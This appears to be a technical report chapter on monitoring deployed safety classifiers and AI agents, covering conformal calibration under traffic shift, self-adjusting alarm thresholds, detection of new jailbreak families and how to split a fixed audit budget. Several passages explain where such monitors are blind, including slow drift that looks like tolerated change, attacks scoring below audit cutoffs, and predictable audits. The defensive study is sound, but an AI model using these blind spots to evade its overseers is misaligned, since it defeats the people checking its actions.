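In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) found that limited weights can fail in a way that is easy to miss. The study covered four classifiers that label prompts as harmful or harmless: two small ones, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two language models, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and ShieldGemma (9 billion). Leong calibrated each one on 300 harmless prompts to produce a set of labels that should include the true label 90% of the time. The new traffic was 200 harmful prompts, all either jailbreaks from public collections, harmful requests reworded by GPT-4o, or requests with added text optimised to fool DeBERTa.

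To estimate the weights, Leong trained a logistic regression to tell old prompts from new ones by their embeddings, the lists of 768 to 4,096 numbers the classifiers use to represent a prompt. The weights could range from 0.1 to 10. For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated old from new perfectly. It gave every old prompt almost no chance of being new, so every weight fell to 0.1. Equal weights have the same effect as no reweighting, but they also give the highest possible effective sample size, 300, so this usual check showed no problem.

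| Classifier | Jailbreaks: gain in coverage | Effective size | Reworded: gain in coverage | Effective size | Added text: gain in coverage | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 16.0 points | 88 | 39.0 points | 46 | 2.0 points | 206 |
| Text-Moderation | 2.0 | 300 | 0.5 | 300 | 0.0 | 300 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2.0 | 300 | 1.5 | 300 | 10.0 | 300 |
| ShieldGemma | 7.5 | 300 | 0.5 | 300 | 6.0 | 300 |

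Coverage here is the share of sets that include the true label. Some of the small gains in the lower three rows come from the formula. Leong gave each new prompt a fixed weight of 1 and each of the 300 old ones a weight of 0.1, or 30 together. To reach 90% of the total weight of 31, the rule had to use the 93rd percentile of the old scores instead of about the 90th, which makes the sets larger whatever the new prompts are like.

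Leong then compressed the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the prompts vary most, before estimating the weights. The regression could no longer separate the groups perfectly. On the jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again with 64 dimensions, and both models' weights collapsed with 128. Leong didn't measure the recovery on the other two kinds of prompt.

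Part of the collapse may be overfitting. As a control, Leong randomly split harmless prompts into pretend old and new groups, so there was no real difference to find. With Text-Moderation's embeddings, the regression still sorted its own training prompts with 94% accuracy, but its AUROC on held-out prompts was 0.53, hardly better than guessing. With 768 numbers per prompt and only 500 prompts, it could find a chance pattern that separated the groups. DeBERTa's weights stayed nearly equal in this control, as they should. Leong couldn't run the control on the two larger models.

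The company could guard against both problems by testing its classifier on held-out runs. If the classifier can't tell old runs from current ones, its weights are noise. If it can tell them apart almost perfectly, the two kinds of traffic barely overlap and reweighting can't help.

The evidence that coverage collapsed is stronger than the evidence that it recovered. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so the labels changed along with the wording. A set that contains both "harmful" and "harmless" also always includes the true label, and Leong didn't measure how often the classifiers gave such sets. Some of the recovered coverage may therefore come from classifiers giving both labels more often.

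### The threshold tracker

Adaptive conformal inference doesn't need an estimate of how traffic has changed. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced it for forecasts. After each outcome, their method adjusts the error level that it uses to look up a threshold among recent scores. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, describe a simpler version, the threshold tracker, which moves the threshold itself. For a monitor, the rule after each run is:

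- If the run raised an alarm, t rises by g(1 − alpha).
- If it didn't, t falls by g × alpha.

The gain g sets how fast t moves. With g = 0.01 and a 1% target, an alarm raises t by 0.0099 and a quiet run lowers it by 0.0001. One alarm therefore cancels out 99 quiet runs, and t stays level only if one run in 100 raises an alarm. If scores rise or fall, t moves in the same direction because alarms become more or less common.

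To see why the alarm rate stays at alpha, suppose A of the next N runs raise an alarm, and add up all the moves:

t at the end − t at the start = g(1 − alpha)A − g × alpha × (N − A) = g(A − alpha × N)

Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, because every value of t between the first and the last cancels out. Dividing by gN and rearranging gives

A/N = alpha + (t at the end − t at the start) / (gN)

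If t stays within a range of width D, the alarm rate differs from alpha by at most D/(gN). When scores are between 0 and 1, t stays in such a range because no run can raise an alarm once t is above 1, so t falls, and every run raises one once t is below 0, so t rises. D is therefore at most 1 + g, which is 1.01 when g is 0.01. Over the company's million daily runs, the alarm rate is within about 0.01 percentage points of 1%.

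The result follows from arithmetic alone, without assumptions about probability, so the runs needn't be exchangeable or independent, and it holds even if an adversary picks the scores. Gibbs and Candès prove a similar bound for their version and tested it on forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate. The adaptive rule performed well on all 12 stocks they examined, while a fixed rule that aimed for 90% coverage failed for long periods on some of them, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis.

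The same arithmetic shows why a steady alarm rate is no evidence that the monitor detects attacks, because the sum counts alarms whether or not they were correct. Atarmla compares trusting that rate to treating a balanced ledger as proof that nothing was stolen.

A tracker can even make detection worse. Suppose 5% of the company's runs suddenly become attacks that all score about 0.95, higher than any harmless run. A fixed threshold of 0.8 would catch every one. The tracker would keep raising t until only 1% of runs triggered an alarm, so it would catch at most about a fifth of the attacks, and the alarm rate would look normal again. The company could prevent this by capping t at, say, 0.85. It would then lose the guarantee whenever harmless scores rose past the cap, but the alarm rate would stay visibly high during a surge of high-scoring attacks.

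### How many alarms a change can cause

Atarmla uses the telescoping sum to calculate how much evidence a change in scores can leave. The results concern changes that raise every score by the same amount. This could happen if the company scored each action of a single long-running agent and something made all the actions look more suspicious.

If the scores rise by 0.5 and stay there, the threshold t must end up 0.5 higher than it otherwise would have. A step with an alarm leaves t higher by g = 0.01 than a step without one, so the rise causes 0.5/0.01 = 50 extra alarms, give or take one. The alarm rate then returns to 1%, even if the scores stay high for a year.

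If the scores instead drift upward by 0.00001 a step, t has to rise at the same rate to keep up. This increases the alarm rate by 0.00001/0.01, or 0.1 percentage points, from 1% to 1.1%. After 50,000 steps the scores have risen by 0.5, and there have again been about 50 extra alarms, this time scattered among 500 ordinary ones. If the drift is 0.0099 a step or more, the tracker can't keep up and the alarm rate approaches 100%.

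A smaller gain makes changes easier to notice, but the threshold then takes longer to adjust after a harmless change:

| Gain g | Extra alarms after a lasting rise of 0.5 | Alarm rate during a drift of 0.00001 a step | Largest error in the alarm rate over a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 1.01% | 0.001 points |
| 0.01 | 50 | 1.1% | 0.01 points |
| 0.001 | 500 | 2% | 0.1 points |
| 0.0001 | 5,000 | 11% | 1 point |

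Whether anyone would notice 50 extra alarms depends on how much the count normally varies. If alarms were independent, the number in a million steps would have a standard deviation of about 100, and 50 more would be lost in the noise. But a tracker's alarms aren't independent, because each one raises t and makes the next less likely. Atarmla shows that the standard deviation of the count levels off at about

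√(alpha(1 − alpha) / (g × f))

where f is the density of scores at the threshold. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, this is only about two alarms, and 50 extra would stand out.

Atarmla simulated two detectors that tested for unusual alarm rates over windows of 800 steps, with a 10% target. One assumed independent alarms, and the other used the correct formula. Neither gave a false warning in 40 fault-free trials. When a drift added 1.6 percentage points to the alarm rate, the first detector detected it in 12% of trials and the second in all of them.

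The company could get the same information by recording t, since the number of extra alarms is the change in t divided by g. Neither number shows why the scores rose. A harmless update that added 0.5 to every score would cause the same 50 alarms as a hijacked agent.

Rare attacks, however, hardly affect t. If ten runs in a million are attacks, the tracker works much like a fixed threshold, except that it follows the harmless traffic.

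### The blind set

A cleverer rule for reading the scores doesn't fully solve slow drift, because no rule can detect an attack that looks exactly like a harmless change the monitor must tolerate. A fault here is any harmful change that moves the scores over time. Atarmla proves that when the monitor must tolerate drift up to a given speed, the blind set (the faults that no rule can reliably detect) extends to twice that speed.

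Suppose the company requires the probability of a false alarm to stay at or below alpha for any harmless drift of up to 0.00001 a step, in either direction. Consider two situations:

| | Harmless drift per step | Fault per step | Observed change per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | +0.00001 | none | +0.00001 |
| Fault | −0.00001 | +0.00002 | +0.00001 |

With the same random noise, the two situations produce scores with the same distribution, so the monitor detects the fault with probability at most alpha, no matter how large the fault grows. The same argument applies to the tracker.

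This is a worst case. If harmless scores are steady, a fault of 0.00002 a step makes the scores rise faster than the tolerated speed, and a good rule might detect it. Even then, a fault of up to 0.00001 a step is undetectable because it looks exactly like tolerated drift. To do better, the company would need information from outside the scores, or would have to set a lower limit on harmless drift.

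A company that uses a tracker may be tolerating drift without having decided to. If its staff ignore any alarm rate within 0.1 percentage points of the target, then with g = 0.01 they accept any drift of up to 0.00001 a step as normal. If they also require later checks to accept all such drift, those checks will have a blind set that extends to 0.00002 a step.

*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) found a similar boundary in experiments on agents that predict their next observation with a learned model and treat large prediction errors as a sign of trouble. As the drift in the observations grew, every detector went sharply from missing it to catching it. The position of that boundary depended on the noise, the detector's settings and the environment, and couldn't be predicted from the normal size of the errors alone. The company would therefore do well to add artificial drifts to recorded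 scores and measure which ones its own monitor catches.

### Methods with and without true labels

The tracker for a monitor uses only the monitor's alarms, but Gibbs and Candès assume that the true outcome becomes known after every prediction, as it usually does in forecasting. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested an extended tracker on four-week forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, with intervals meant to contain the true number 80% of the time. During ten weeks of the winter wave of 2020–21, the official forecast's intervals missed eight times and the extended tracker's missed three times. Much of the improvement came from a second model that used data from all 50 states to predict the errors.

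If the company found out about every attack, including those the monitor missed, it could use a tracker to control the miss rate. The tracker would lower t by g(1 − beta) after each missed attack and raise it by g × beta after each detected one. By the same telescoping sum, the long-run miss rate would be beta for any sequence of attacks, including attacks from families that nobody had sampled.

That guarantee has limited practical use. With g = 0.1, 1,100 attacks must occur before the miss rate is certain to be within one percentage point of beta, which would take 110 days at ten attacks a day. The company would also have to find out about every attack its monitor missed. False alarms would have no limit, because t would fall as low as needed to keep the miss rate near beta.

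Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study a case closer to the company's, in which nobody ever checks the predictions that the system acts on. For each input, the system either makes a prediction or asks for the true label, but never both. A prediction is a set of labels that includes every label whose estimated probability is within m of the most likely one. If m = 0 the set holds only the top label, and if m = 1 it holds all of them. The method chooses m as follows:

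1. With a small fixed probability, ask for the true label and make no prediction.
2. Otherwise choose m at random from a list, favouring values with a better estimated record, and output the set of labels.
3. After each request for a label, work out how every m on the list would have done. A value scores zero if its set would have left out the true label, and otherwise scores more the smaller m is.
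4. Add these results to each value's record, giving them extra weight to stand in for the inputs with no label.

This works because one true label is enough to evaluate every m, including values the system has never used. The method uses about T^(2/3) labels over T inputs. Its expected coverage is at most (2√(ln M) + 1)/T^(1/3) below the level the user chooses, where M is the number of values on the list.

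Skalse and colleagues tested the method on prompts from WildGuardMix, which includes plain requests and versions rewritten to evade safeguards. A small classifier trained only on plain prompts sorted prompts into one safe class and 13 kinds of risk. Its accuracy was 78.5% on 8,584 plain prompts and 59.1% on 6,404 rewritten ones. With the level set at 75% and 64 values of m, the sets for rewritten prompts included the true label 72.1% of the time and held about three of the 14 labels on average. The guaranteed rate for a stream of that length was much lower, about 48%.

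The researchers also compared the method with adaptive conformal inference, which received the true label after every prediction. At similar coverage, adaptive conformal inference gave only slightly smaller sets, even though the new method used labels for only about 5% of the prompts. This is encouraging evidence that a system can adjust to rewritten attacks using labels for a few randomly chosen prompts. However, the attacks didn't respond to the system, and the theory assumes that the whole sequence of inputs is fixed in advance. An attacker who rewords a request after each refusal breaks that assumption.

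WildGuardMix also contains many harmful prompts, while the company's attacks are rare. For a million runs a day, the method would need about 10,000 labels, which could come from random audits. With ten attacks a day, those labels would include about one attack every ten days. Coverage is an average over all runs, so a monitor that labelled every run harmless would be right 99.999% of the time while missing every attack.

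## Detecting that a new kind of attack has arrived

The company can't bound its miss rate on an attack family it has never sampled, but it may be able to detect that such a family has arrived. A novelty test measures how much recent runs differ from everything in the calibration set, whereas the monitor's suspicion score measures how harmful a run looks. A novelty alarm can therefore go off without a harm alarm, and vice versa. For example, a customer who starts using the agent to plan chemistry experiments may produce runs that are all novel and harmless, while an attacker who reuses a well-known prompt injection produces a harmful run that isn't novel.

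The company can set the threshold for a novelty alarm without samples of the new attack, as it can for a harm alarm, but how often the novelty alarm catches that attack depends on the attack.

### Persist-3

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, describe a novelty alarm for streams of jailbreak prompts. They define a source as one attack method used against one model, and they calibrate on several known sources. For each new prompt, their method, Persist-3, works as follows:

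1. Read the model's internal activations before it answers, and compress them to at most 32 numbers.
2. Measure how far these numbers lie from the centre of each known source, allowing for how much that source's own prompts vary.
3. Turn each distance into a conformal p-value, so that a small p means the prompt is unusual for that source.
4. For each source, average −log p over the last ten prompts. This is the evidence against that source.
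5. Take the smallest of these averages.
6. Raise an alarm if it stays at or above a fixed cutoff for three prompts in a row.

When prompts come from a known source, the p-values against that source are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the evidence averages about 1. The main test used a cutoff of 2.556, which the evidence from ten p-values of about 0.08 would reach.

Suppose there are two known sources, A and B:

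| Last ten prompts | Evidence against A | Evidence against B | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from A | 1.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| All from B | 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All from a new source | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Five from A, then five from B | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 |

Persist-3 has to reject every known source before raising an alarm, because a single good match is enough to explain the stream. A stream from A gives strong evidence against B, so a rule that raised an alarm whenever any one known source looked unlikely would go off on every ordinary attack from A.

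In the last row, each prompt fits one of the known sources, but neither source fits all ten, so the smaller value rises above the cutoff. After one more prompt from B, the evidence against B drops to 2.4 and the crossing ends. Requiring three crossings in a row filters out many brief ones like this. In tests on short streams, this let Qian and colleagues use a lower cutoff within the same limits on false alarms, which raised detection of new sources from 21% with a single crossing to 47%.

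### Tests on held-out sources

The researchers used eleven jailbreak methods, four open models and two collections of harmful requests. In each of 330 tests, they left one method out of calibration, then ran streams of 500 prompts from a known source followed by 500 from the omitted method. They chose cutoffs using only known sources, allowing alarms on at most 1% of validation streams with a single source and at most 5% of those that switched between known sources.

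They compared Persist-3 with SR-DKW, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream. SR-DKW keeps a running value R, which starts at zero. After each prompt, R becomes

(1 + R) × (1 + λ(1 − 2p))

where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and p is the largest of the prompt's p-values, raised slightly to allow for the limited calibration data. If even the best-matching source gives a p below ½, the second factor is above 1 and R grows faster.

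Persist-3 detected the new source in 45.8% of streams and SR-DKW in 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm on 1,835 streams from a single known source. When streams switched between known sources, Persist-3 raised a false alarm in 0.6% of them and SR-DKW in 0.3%. The detection rates are uncertain because there were only eleven methods to leave out, and their 95% intervals overlap (34% to 63% for Persist-3 and 49% to 79% for SR-DKW). Restricting SR-DKW to the last ten prompts cut its detection rate to 37.7%, which is stronger evidence that a long memory helps than the comparison with Persist-3.

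An alarm with a long memory can also raise more false alarms on longer streams. In a separate test with a stricter limit on false alarms, SR-DKW raised none on known-source streams of 40 prompts, but raised false alarms on 14.8% of streams of 1,000 prompts. Persist-3 did so on 1.0% of the longer streams. A company should therefore calibrate a cumulative alarm on streams as long as those it will monitor.

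Detection varied greatly between attack methods, and almost all the variation was associated with distance to the nearest known source. The correlation between detection and the average evidence against that source was 0.98. The company can't calculate this distance for an attack it has never seen, so it can't tell in advance whether a new method will be easy to detect.

Qian and colleagues also prove that Persist-3 will detect a new source with probability at least 1 − η if the window contains at least

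b² / (2Δ²) × log(3K/η)

prompts. K is the number of known sources, Δ is the amount by which the expected evidence exceeds the cutoff for the nearest source, and b is the largest possible evidence from one prompt. With ten sources, 100 calibration prompts from each and Δ = 1, a 95% guarantee needs a window of about 70 prompts. At the actual window of ten, the bound promises nothing in this example, so the case for Persist-3 rests on the experiments.

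Those experiments are exploratory because the researchers designed them after seeing earlier results on the held-out sources. A different split of the same data gave a detection rate of 41% on short streams, compared with 47% originally.

### Adding a novelty alarm to a guardrail

In another test, Qian and colleagues added each novelty alarm to an existing guardrail that checks prompts one at a time. Once the alarm sounded, the system escalated every later prompt in the stream. The table shows the share of originally successful attacks that each system blocked or escalated.

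| Guardrail | Alone | With Persist-3 | With SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

The gains of 7.0 to 10.0 percentage points depend on the assumption that escalation always prevents harm. They also come from replaying recorded prompts, so no attacker could react. Qian and colleagues point out that adding any trigger to a guardrail can only increase the number of attacks it stops.

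A fairer test is whether the novelty alarm picked out successful attacks better than chance. For every 100 extra prompts it escalated, it stopped between 5.3 and 7.7 successful attacks. Successful attacks made up 5.9% of all prompts in these streams, so escalating 100 prompts at random would have stopped about as many. This suggests that the alarm is mainly useful for alerting the company that something has changed, rather than for choosing which prompts to block.

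### One source at a time

Persist-3 assumes a stream of attack prompts that come from one source at a time, but only about ten in a million of the company's runs are attacks. If the company applied Persist-3 to every run, harmless work would raise novelty alarms because it resembles no known attack. Treating harmless traffic as another known source would prevent this, but one attack among nine harmless runs would then hardly change the average.

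The company would first have to separate out the attacks. It could use runs that reviewers have confirmed as attacks, but it would need twelve to fill all three of Persist-3's overlapping windows. If random audits of alarms find only one every twenty days, collecting them would take eight months. Using every run that raises a harm alarm would be faster, but nearly all of these runs are harmless, and any new family that scores below t would be left out. A more practical choice is to examine all the runs from an account after confirming one attack from it.

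Even a pure stream of attacks may mix sources. When streams alternated between known and new sources every 12 prompts, Persist-3 raised an alarm in 45% of the new-source segments. When they alternated every three prompts, it raised an alarm in only 8% of those segments, although it still caught at least one in 61% of streams. Frequent switching also caused false alarms, which occurred in 61% of streams that switched between known sources every five prompts, compared with 2.7% of those that switched every 40.

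### A test on the monitor's scores

A simpler novelty test needs no samples of known attacks. Leong compared the latest 100 or 200 scores from a safety classifier with a fixed set of scores from harmless prompts, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic:

D = max over s of |share of recent scores at or below s − share of reference scores at or below s|

To set the cutoff, Leong recorded the highest D in each of 50 streams of harmless prompts and took the 97th percentile of these maximums. Using the maximums accounts for checking D after every prompt.

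The main experiment had 800 tests, covering four classifiers and five kinds of change. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different collection, most of them harmful. A test counted as a success if the alarm sounded after the switch but not on a matching stream of harmless prompts. The success rate was 86.8%, with an average delay of 39.7 prompts for the shorter window. Every failure involved a false alarm, either before the switch or on the matching stream, and no change went completely unnoticed.

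These were very large changes, from entirely harmless to mostly harmful traffic in one step. In one experiment the cutoff was 0.292, so roughly 29 of the last 100 scores had to move past the harmless ones. When Leong simulated streams in which only some prompts changed, the test detected 80% of cases only if at least 20% of the prompts changed. A running total of small deviations, similar to the one in CURA, could detect a change in 4% of prompts, but took about 930 prompts. For the company, 4% would be 40,000 attacks a day. Neither test would detect ten attacks in a million runs, so the company would have to apply them to small groups of runs, such as those from one account.

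Ordinary variety in the inputs can also look like a change. When Leong ran one classifier on a mixture of harmless conversations, code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture reduced the rate to 2.6%. The running-total test gave contradictory results. It raised false alarms on nearly every mixed stream in one run, but its false-alarm rate barely changed in another.

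### Has the monitor become less accurate?

Many changes in traffic don't affect a monitor's accuracy. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) that detecting a change doesn't show how it affects the model. Several researchers have therefore tried to detect falling accuracy directly, without labels for the new cases.

One approach is to train a second model to predict the first model's errors. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, use labelled data to choose a cutoff that separates probable large errors from small ones. After deployment, they raise an alarm if the share of cases above the cutoff rises by more than a set tolerance plus a margin for chance. The method can work even when the error predictor is quite inaccurate. On four data sets, including house prices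 and credit records, the predictor explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, yet usually at least three-quarters of the cases it flagged in changed data had large errors.

The limit on false alarms assumes that small errors mistaken for large ones don't become more common. For a monitor facing new attacks, missed alarms are a greater worry than false ones. An error predictor trained on known mistakes may be just as wrong about a new attack as the monitor is.

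Another approach uses disagreement between models. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) train a classifier whose final layer can produce many plausible versions of itself. They find the version that disagrees most often with the main prediction and raise an alarm if this disagreement is unusually high compared with familiar data.

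They tested the method on predictions of whether hospital patients would die within 14 days. The model lost little accuracy on patients admitted in later years, and the method raised few alarms. When the researchers trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added other age groups to the test data, accuracy fell and the method detected the change. Its results were less consistent on small samples from other datasets. With 50 cases, it detected 99% of harmful changes in tissue images but 69% in heart-disease records, where the detection rate varied widely between repetitions.

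The company could also require evidence that accuracy has not fallen. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each prediction is correct and compares the average on new data with the average on labelled test data. It approves the new data only if it can reject the hypothesis that accuracy fell by more than a chosen margin, and otherwise returns "inconclusive". This is a safer default, but it requires the probabilities to be accurate on the new data, which Pouget and colleagues say is impossible to ensure without assumptions about how the new data differ. The company faces the same obstacle when it tries to bound its miss rate from calibration data alone.

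Average accuracy is also a poor measure when attacks are rare, because it hardly changes even if the monitor misses all of them. Averaging over the whole deployment makes recent failures even harder to see. Amoukou and colleagues track an average that starts when monitoring begins, as does *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026). After a million cases, 10,000 consecutive errors would raise the average error rate by only about one percentage point.

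### Attacks that raise no novelty alarm

An attacker who needs only one successful run leaves no stream to test. The company could instead calculate conformal p-values for each run separately and raise an alarm if a run were unusual both for harmless traffic and for every known attack family. But nearly all these alarms would be false because attacks are so rare, as with ordinary harm alarms.

New attacks can also resemble old traffic. This is less worrying when they resemble a known attack family, because the existing threshold may catch them too, but attacks that resemble harmless traffic can escape both kinds of alarm. In one of Leong's tests, most of the attacks scored as safe on the classifier they targeted, and the score test failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs. The runs reused only 22 attacks, so this result is an illustration rather than an estimate of the miss rate. A new family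 that arrives gradually may also go unnoticed for longer, as slow drift does under a self-adjusting threshold.

### Responding to a novelty alarm

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) points out that these statistical tests don't come with procedures for responding to an alarm. Nguyen and colleagues list options including deeper audits, retraining, and running a replacement model alongside the current one before switching. Leong recommends investigating the change and labelling a sample of cases.

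The company should usually audit first, because a novelty alarm doesn't show whether the new runs are harmful. It should audit a random sample of the new runs as well as those with high suspicion scores, since a new attack may score low. If at least 10% of the new runs are attacks, 29 random audits have a 95% chance of finding one, but if only 1% are, the same chance requires 299 audits.

The company should also check for a technical cause. Leest and colleagues distinguish changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares a model's inputs. For example, an update that reformats the agent's logs could make every run look new.

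*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses two tests to narrow down the cause of an alarm. Both work like a series of bets against the assumption that nothing unexpected has changed. If that assumption is true, a bettor who starts with $1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, so an alarm set at $100 has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely. The first test uses only inputs. The second also uses true outcomes, which the company would have to get from audits, and reweights old cases to adapt to mild changes in the inputs. If only the second test raises an alarm, the same inputs probably now lead to different outcomes. If both do, the inputs may have moved too far from the old data for reweighting to help.

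While it investigates, the company can lower t for the affected customers. If they account for 10,000 runs a day, lowering t from 0.8 to 0.5 raises their false alarms from about 100 to 1,000 a day. Doing this for all traffic would produce too many alarms to review, but it may be reasonable for a few days on a small part of it. Lowering t helps only if some of the new attacks score between 0.5 and 0.8.

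If audits find only harmless new uses, the company should add fresh runs of that kind to its harmless calibration set. It should wait for the audits so that no attacks get into that set.

If audits find a new attack family, the company can add it to the known families and the red team can produce more examples. Qian and colleagues say that the calibration cases for a new source should be collected after the alarm and shouldn't include the prompts that triggered it. The company noticed those prompts because they looked unusual, so they may not be typical of the new family.

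## Dividing a fixed audit budget

Reviewers can examine only a small share of the company's runs, so someone has to decide which ones.

### A budget sets its own threshold

Suppose one part of the company's service handles 100,000 runs a day and reviewers can audit 1,000. The obvious plan is to audit the 1,000 runs with the highest scores. The audit threshold is then the 1,000th-highest score, regardless of the threshold t that the company calibrated for alarms. If t produces 5,000 alarms, reviewers leave 4,000 of them unaudited. If t produces 300, they also audit 700 runs that raised no alarm. In general, with a budget of B audits for N runs, the audit threshold is the score that a fraction B/N of runs reach.

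Under this plan, an attack that scores below the top 1% is never audited, however often the attacker repeats it. The company could audit 365,000 runs a year without ever seeing such an attack, and the audit results would not show that any had been missed.

Random audits can catch attacks that score too low to be audited otherwise. Suppose the company audits the 800 highest-scoring runs and draws another 200 at random from all 100,000. (One or two of the 200 will usually be among the 800 already.) Every run then has at least a 0.2% chance of an audit, and an attacker can't reduce that minimum by getting a lower score.

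Auditing 0.2% of low-scoring runs will almost always miss an attack that takes only one run. But some attacks need many runs, such as copying a large database a few records at a time. If an attack takes 500 low-scoring runs, the chance that reviewers audit at least one of them is 1 − 0.998^500, or about 63%. If reviewers recognise the attack in only half the runs they audit, the chance of detecting it is about 39%. One run of a slow theft may look innocent on its own, so reviewers should probably see the account's other runs too.

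### When another random audit beats another scored one

Let r be the number of random audits, which leaves B − r for the highest scores. Let q be the chance that the next attack is of a kind the monitor ranks high. Two more functions describe what the audits catch:

- S(m) is the chance that the m highest-scoring runs include a high-ranking attack.
- R(r) is the chance that r random audits include at least one run from a low-ranking attack.

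Ignoring the small chance that a random audit catches a high-ranking attack, total detection is

D(r) = q × S(B − r) + (1 − q) × R(r)

Moving one audit from the scored list to the random draw is worthwhile if

(1 − q) × [R(r + 1) − R(r)] > q × [S(B − r) − S(B − r − 1)]

The left side is what the extra random audit gains, and the right side is what the company loses by dropping the lowest-scoring run from the scored list. If q = 1, the left side is zero and every audit should go to the highest scores. If q = 0, the right side is zero and every audit should be random.

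For values in between, the answer depends on how quickly scored audits run into diminishing returns. Suppose S(m) = m/(m + 100), so the top 100 runs include half of the high-ranking attacks, the top 400 include 80%, and the top 900 include 90%. Suppose also that a high-ranking attack is a single run, while a low-ranking one takes k runs, which makes R(r) = 1 − (1 − r/N)^k. With 100,000 runs and 1,000 audits, the best splits are:

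| q | Best number of random audits, k = 1 | Detection | Best number of random audits, k = 500 | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 91% | 0 | 91% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 82% | 270 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 45% | 550 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 9% | 770 | 95% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 99% |

When low-ranking attacks take only one run, random audits are hardly ever worthwhile. Each adds 0.001 percentage points to R, while even the 1,000th scored audit adds 0.008 points to S, so the first random audit is worthwhile only if q is below about 11%. When low-ranking attacks take 500 runs, the first random audit adds 0.5 points to R and is worthwhile unless q is above about 98%. Random audits are therefore useful for catching attacks almost only when the attacks repeat.

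The company doesn't know q and can't estimate it from the calibration set, because q depends on how unsampled attacks will score. Reserving 200 audits for random draws lowers detection from 91% to 89% if q is 1, and raises it from 0% to 63% if q is 0 and the attack takes 500 runs. That seems a good trade for anyone who isn't nearly certain that the monitor will work.

With about 390 random audits, S and R are both 86%, so detection is 86% for any q. This split gives the best worst-case detection, much like the compromise between theft and sabotage in the earlier example. Using the same reasoning for attacks that take one run would be a mistake, because it would assign nearly every audit at random. That would guarantee 1% detection for every q but give up 91% detection when the monitor works.

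### Screening the same accounts repeatedly

The company could also make every audit random but give riskier cases a higher chance. Press proved in *Strong profiling not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* that auditing in proportion to risk can be no better than ignoring risk when the screening keeps no memory of who has already been checked. An airport checkpoint, for example, may search the same innocent traveller on every trip.

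Suppose one person among N is the culprit. Let p(j) be the probability that it is person j, and a(j) the probability that any given search picks person j. The average number of searches needed to find the culprit is

Σ p(j) / a(j)

If everyone is equally likely to be searched, a(j) = 1/N and the sum is N. If searches are proportional to risk, a(j) = p(j), every term is 1 and the sum is again N, because the searches keep going to the same few high-risk people, most of them innocent. Making a(j) proportional to the square root of p(j) gives the lowest possible average.

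For example, suppose one of 1,000 accounts is malicious, with a 50% chance that it is among ten suspicious accounts and a 50% chance that it is among the other 990. Uniform and proportional screening both take 1,000 audits on average to find it, and square-root screening takes about 600. Square-root screening audits each suspicious account only ten times as often as an ordinary one, though it is roughly 100 times as likely to be malicious. Auditing each account at most once, starting with the suspicious ones, would take about 256 audits on average.

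The company can keep a list of audited runs, so it has no reason to audit the same run twice. But an account that was clean last month may attack today, so an old audit loses its value and the problem becomes more like airport screening. Press also considers screeners who may fail to recognise the culprit. The best rule is then to put extra effort into the cases where recognition is hardest.

### Why inspectors randomise

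The analysis so far assumes that the attacker ignores the audits. Since the 1960s, game theorists have studied how the other side responds to inspections, at first for arms control. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, illustrates this with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. If inspectors never check, passengers stop paying, and fines then make checking profitable. If inspectors check everyone, everyone pays, and the checks cost money but bring in no fines. No fixed choice is stable, so inspectors have to check at random.

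In equilibrium, a passenger expects to lose the same amount either way:

probability of a check × fine = fare

With a €3 fare and a €60 fine, inspectors should check 5% of passengers, which is the fare divided by the fine. The share who travel without paying is the cost of one check divided by the fine, so at €1.20 a check it would be 2%, and the fines would cover the cost of the checks. Munich's treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost, although passengers were checked roughly as often as the formula requires. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare-dodgers often recognised inspectors in time, so the checks weren't really random. An attacker who could predict which runs the company would audit would have the same advantage.

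The company can publish how often it audits, as long as nobody can predict which cases it will pick. *Audit Games* (2013) models a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patient records without a good reason. The hospital commits to an inspection probability for each record and a level of punishment, and the employee chooses a target knowing both. The hospital does at least as well as it would in equilibrium without the commitment, and it doesn't need to keep its method secret. Avenhaus finds a further benefit when inspections sometimes accuse the innocent, because consistently legal behaviour can be an equilibrium in that model only with a credible announcement.

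*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) adds the practical limit that some inspectors can examine only some targets. A database expert may not recognise help with a dangerous pathogen, so 1,000 audits by the wrong reviewers may be only as useful as far fewer audits by the right ones.

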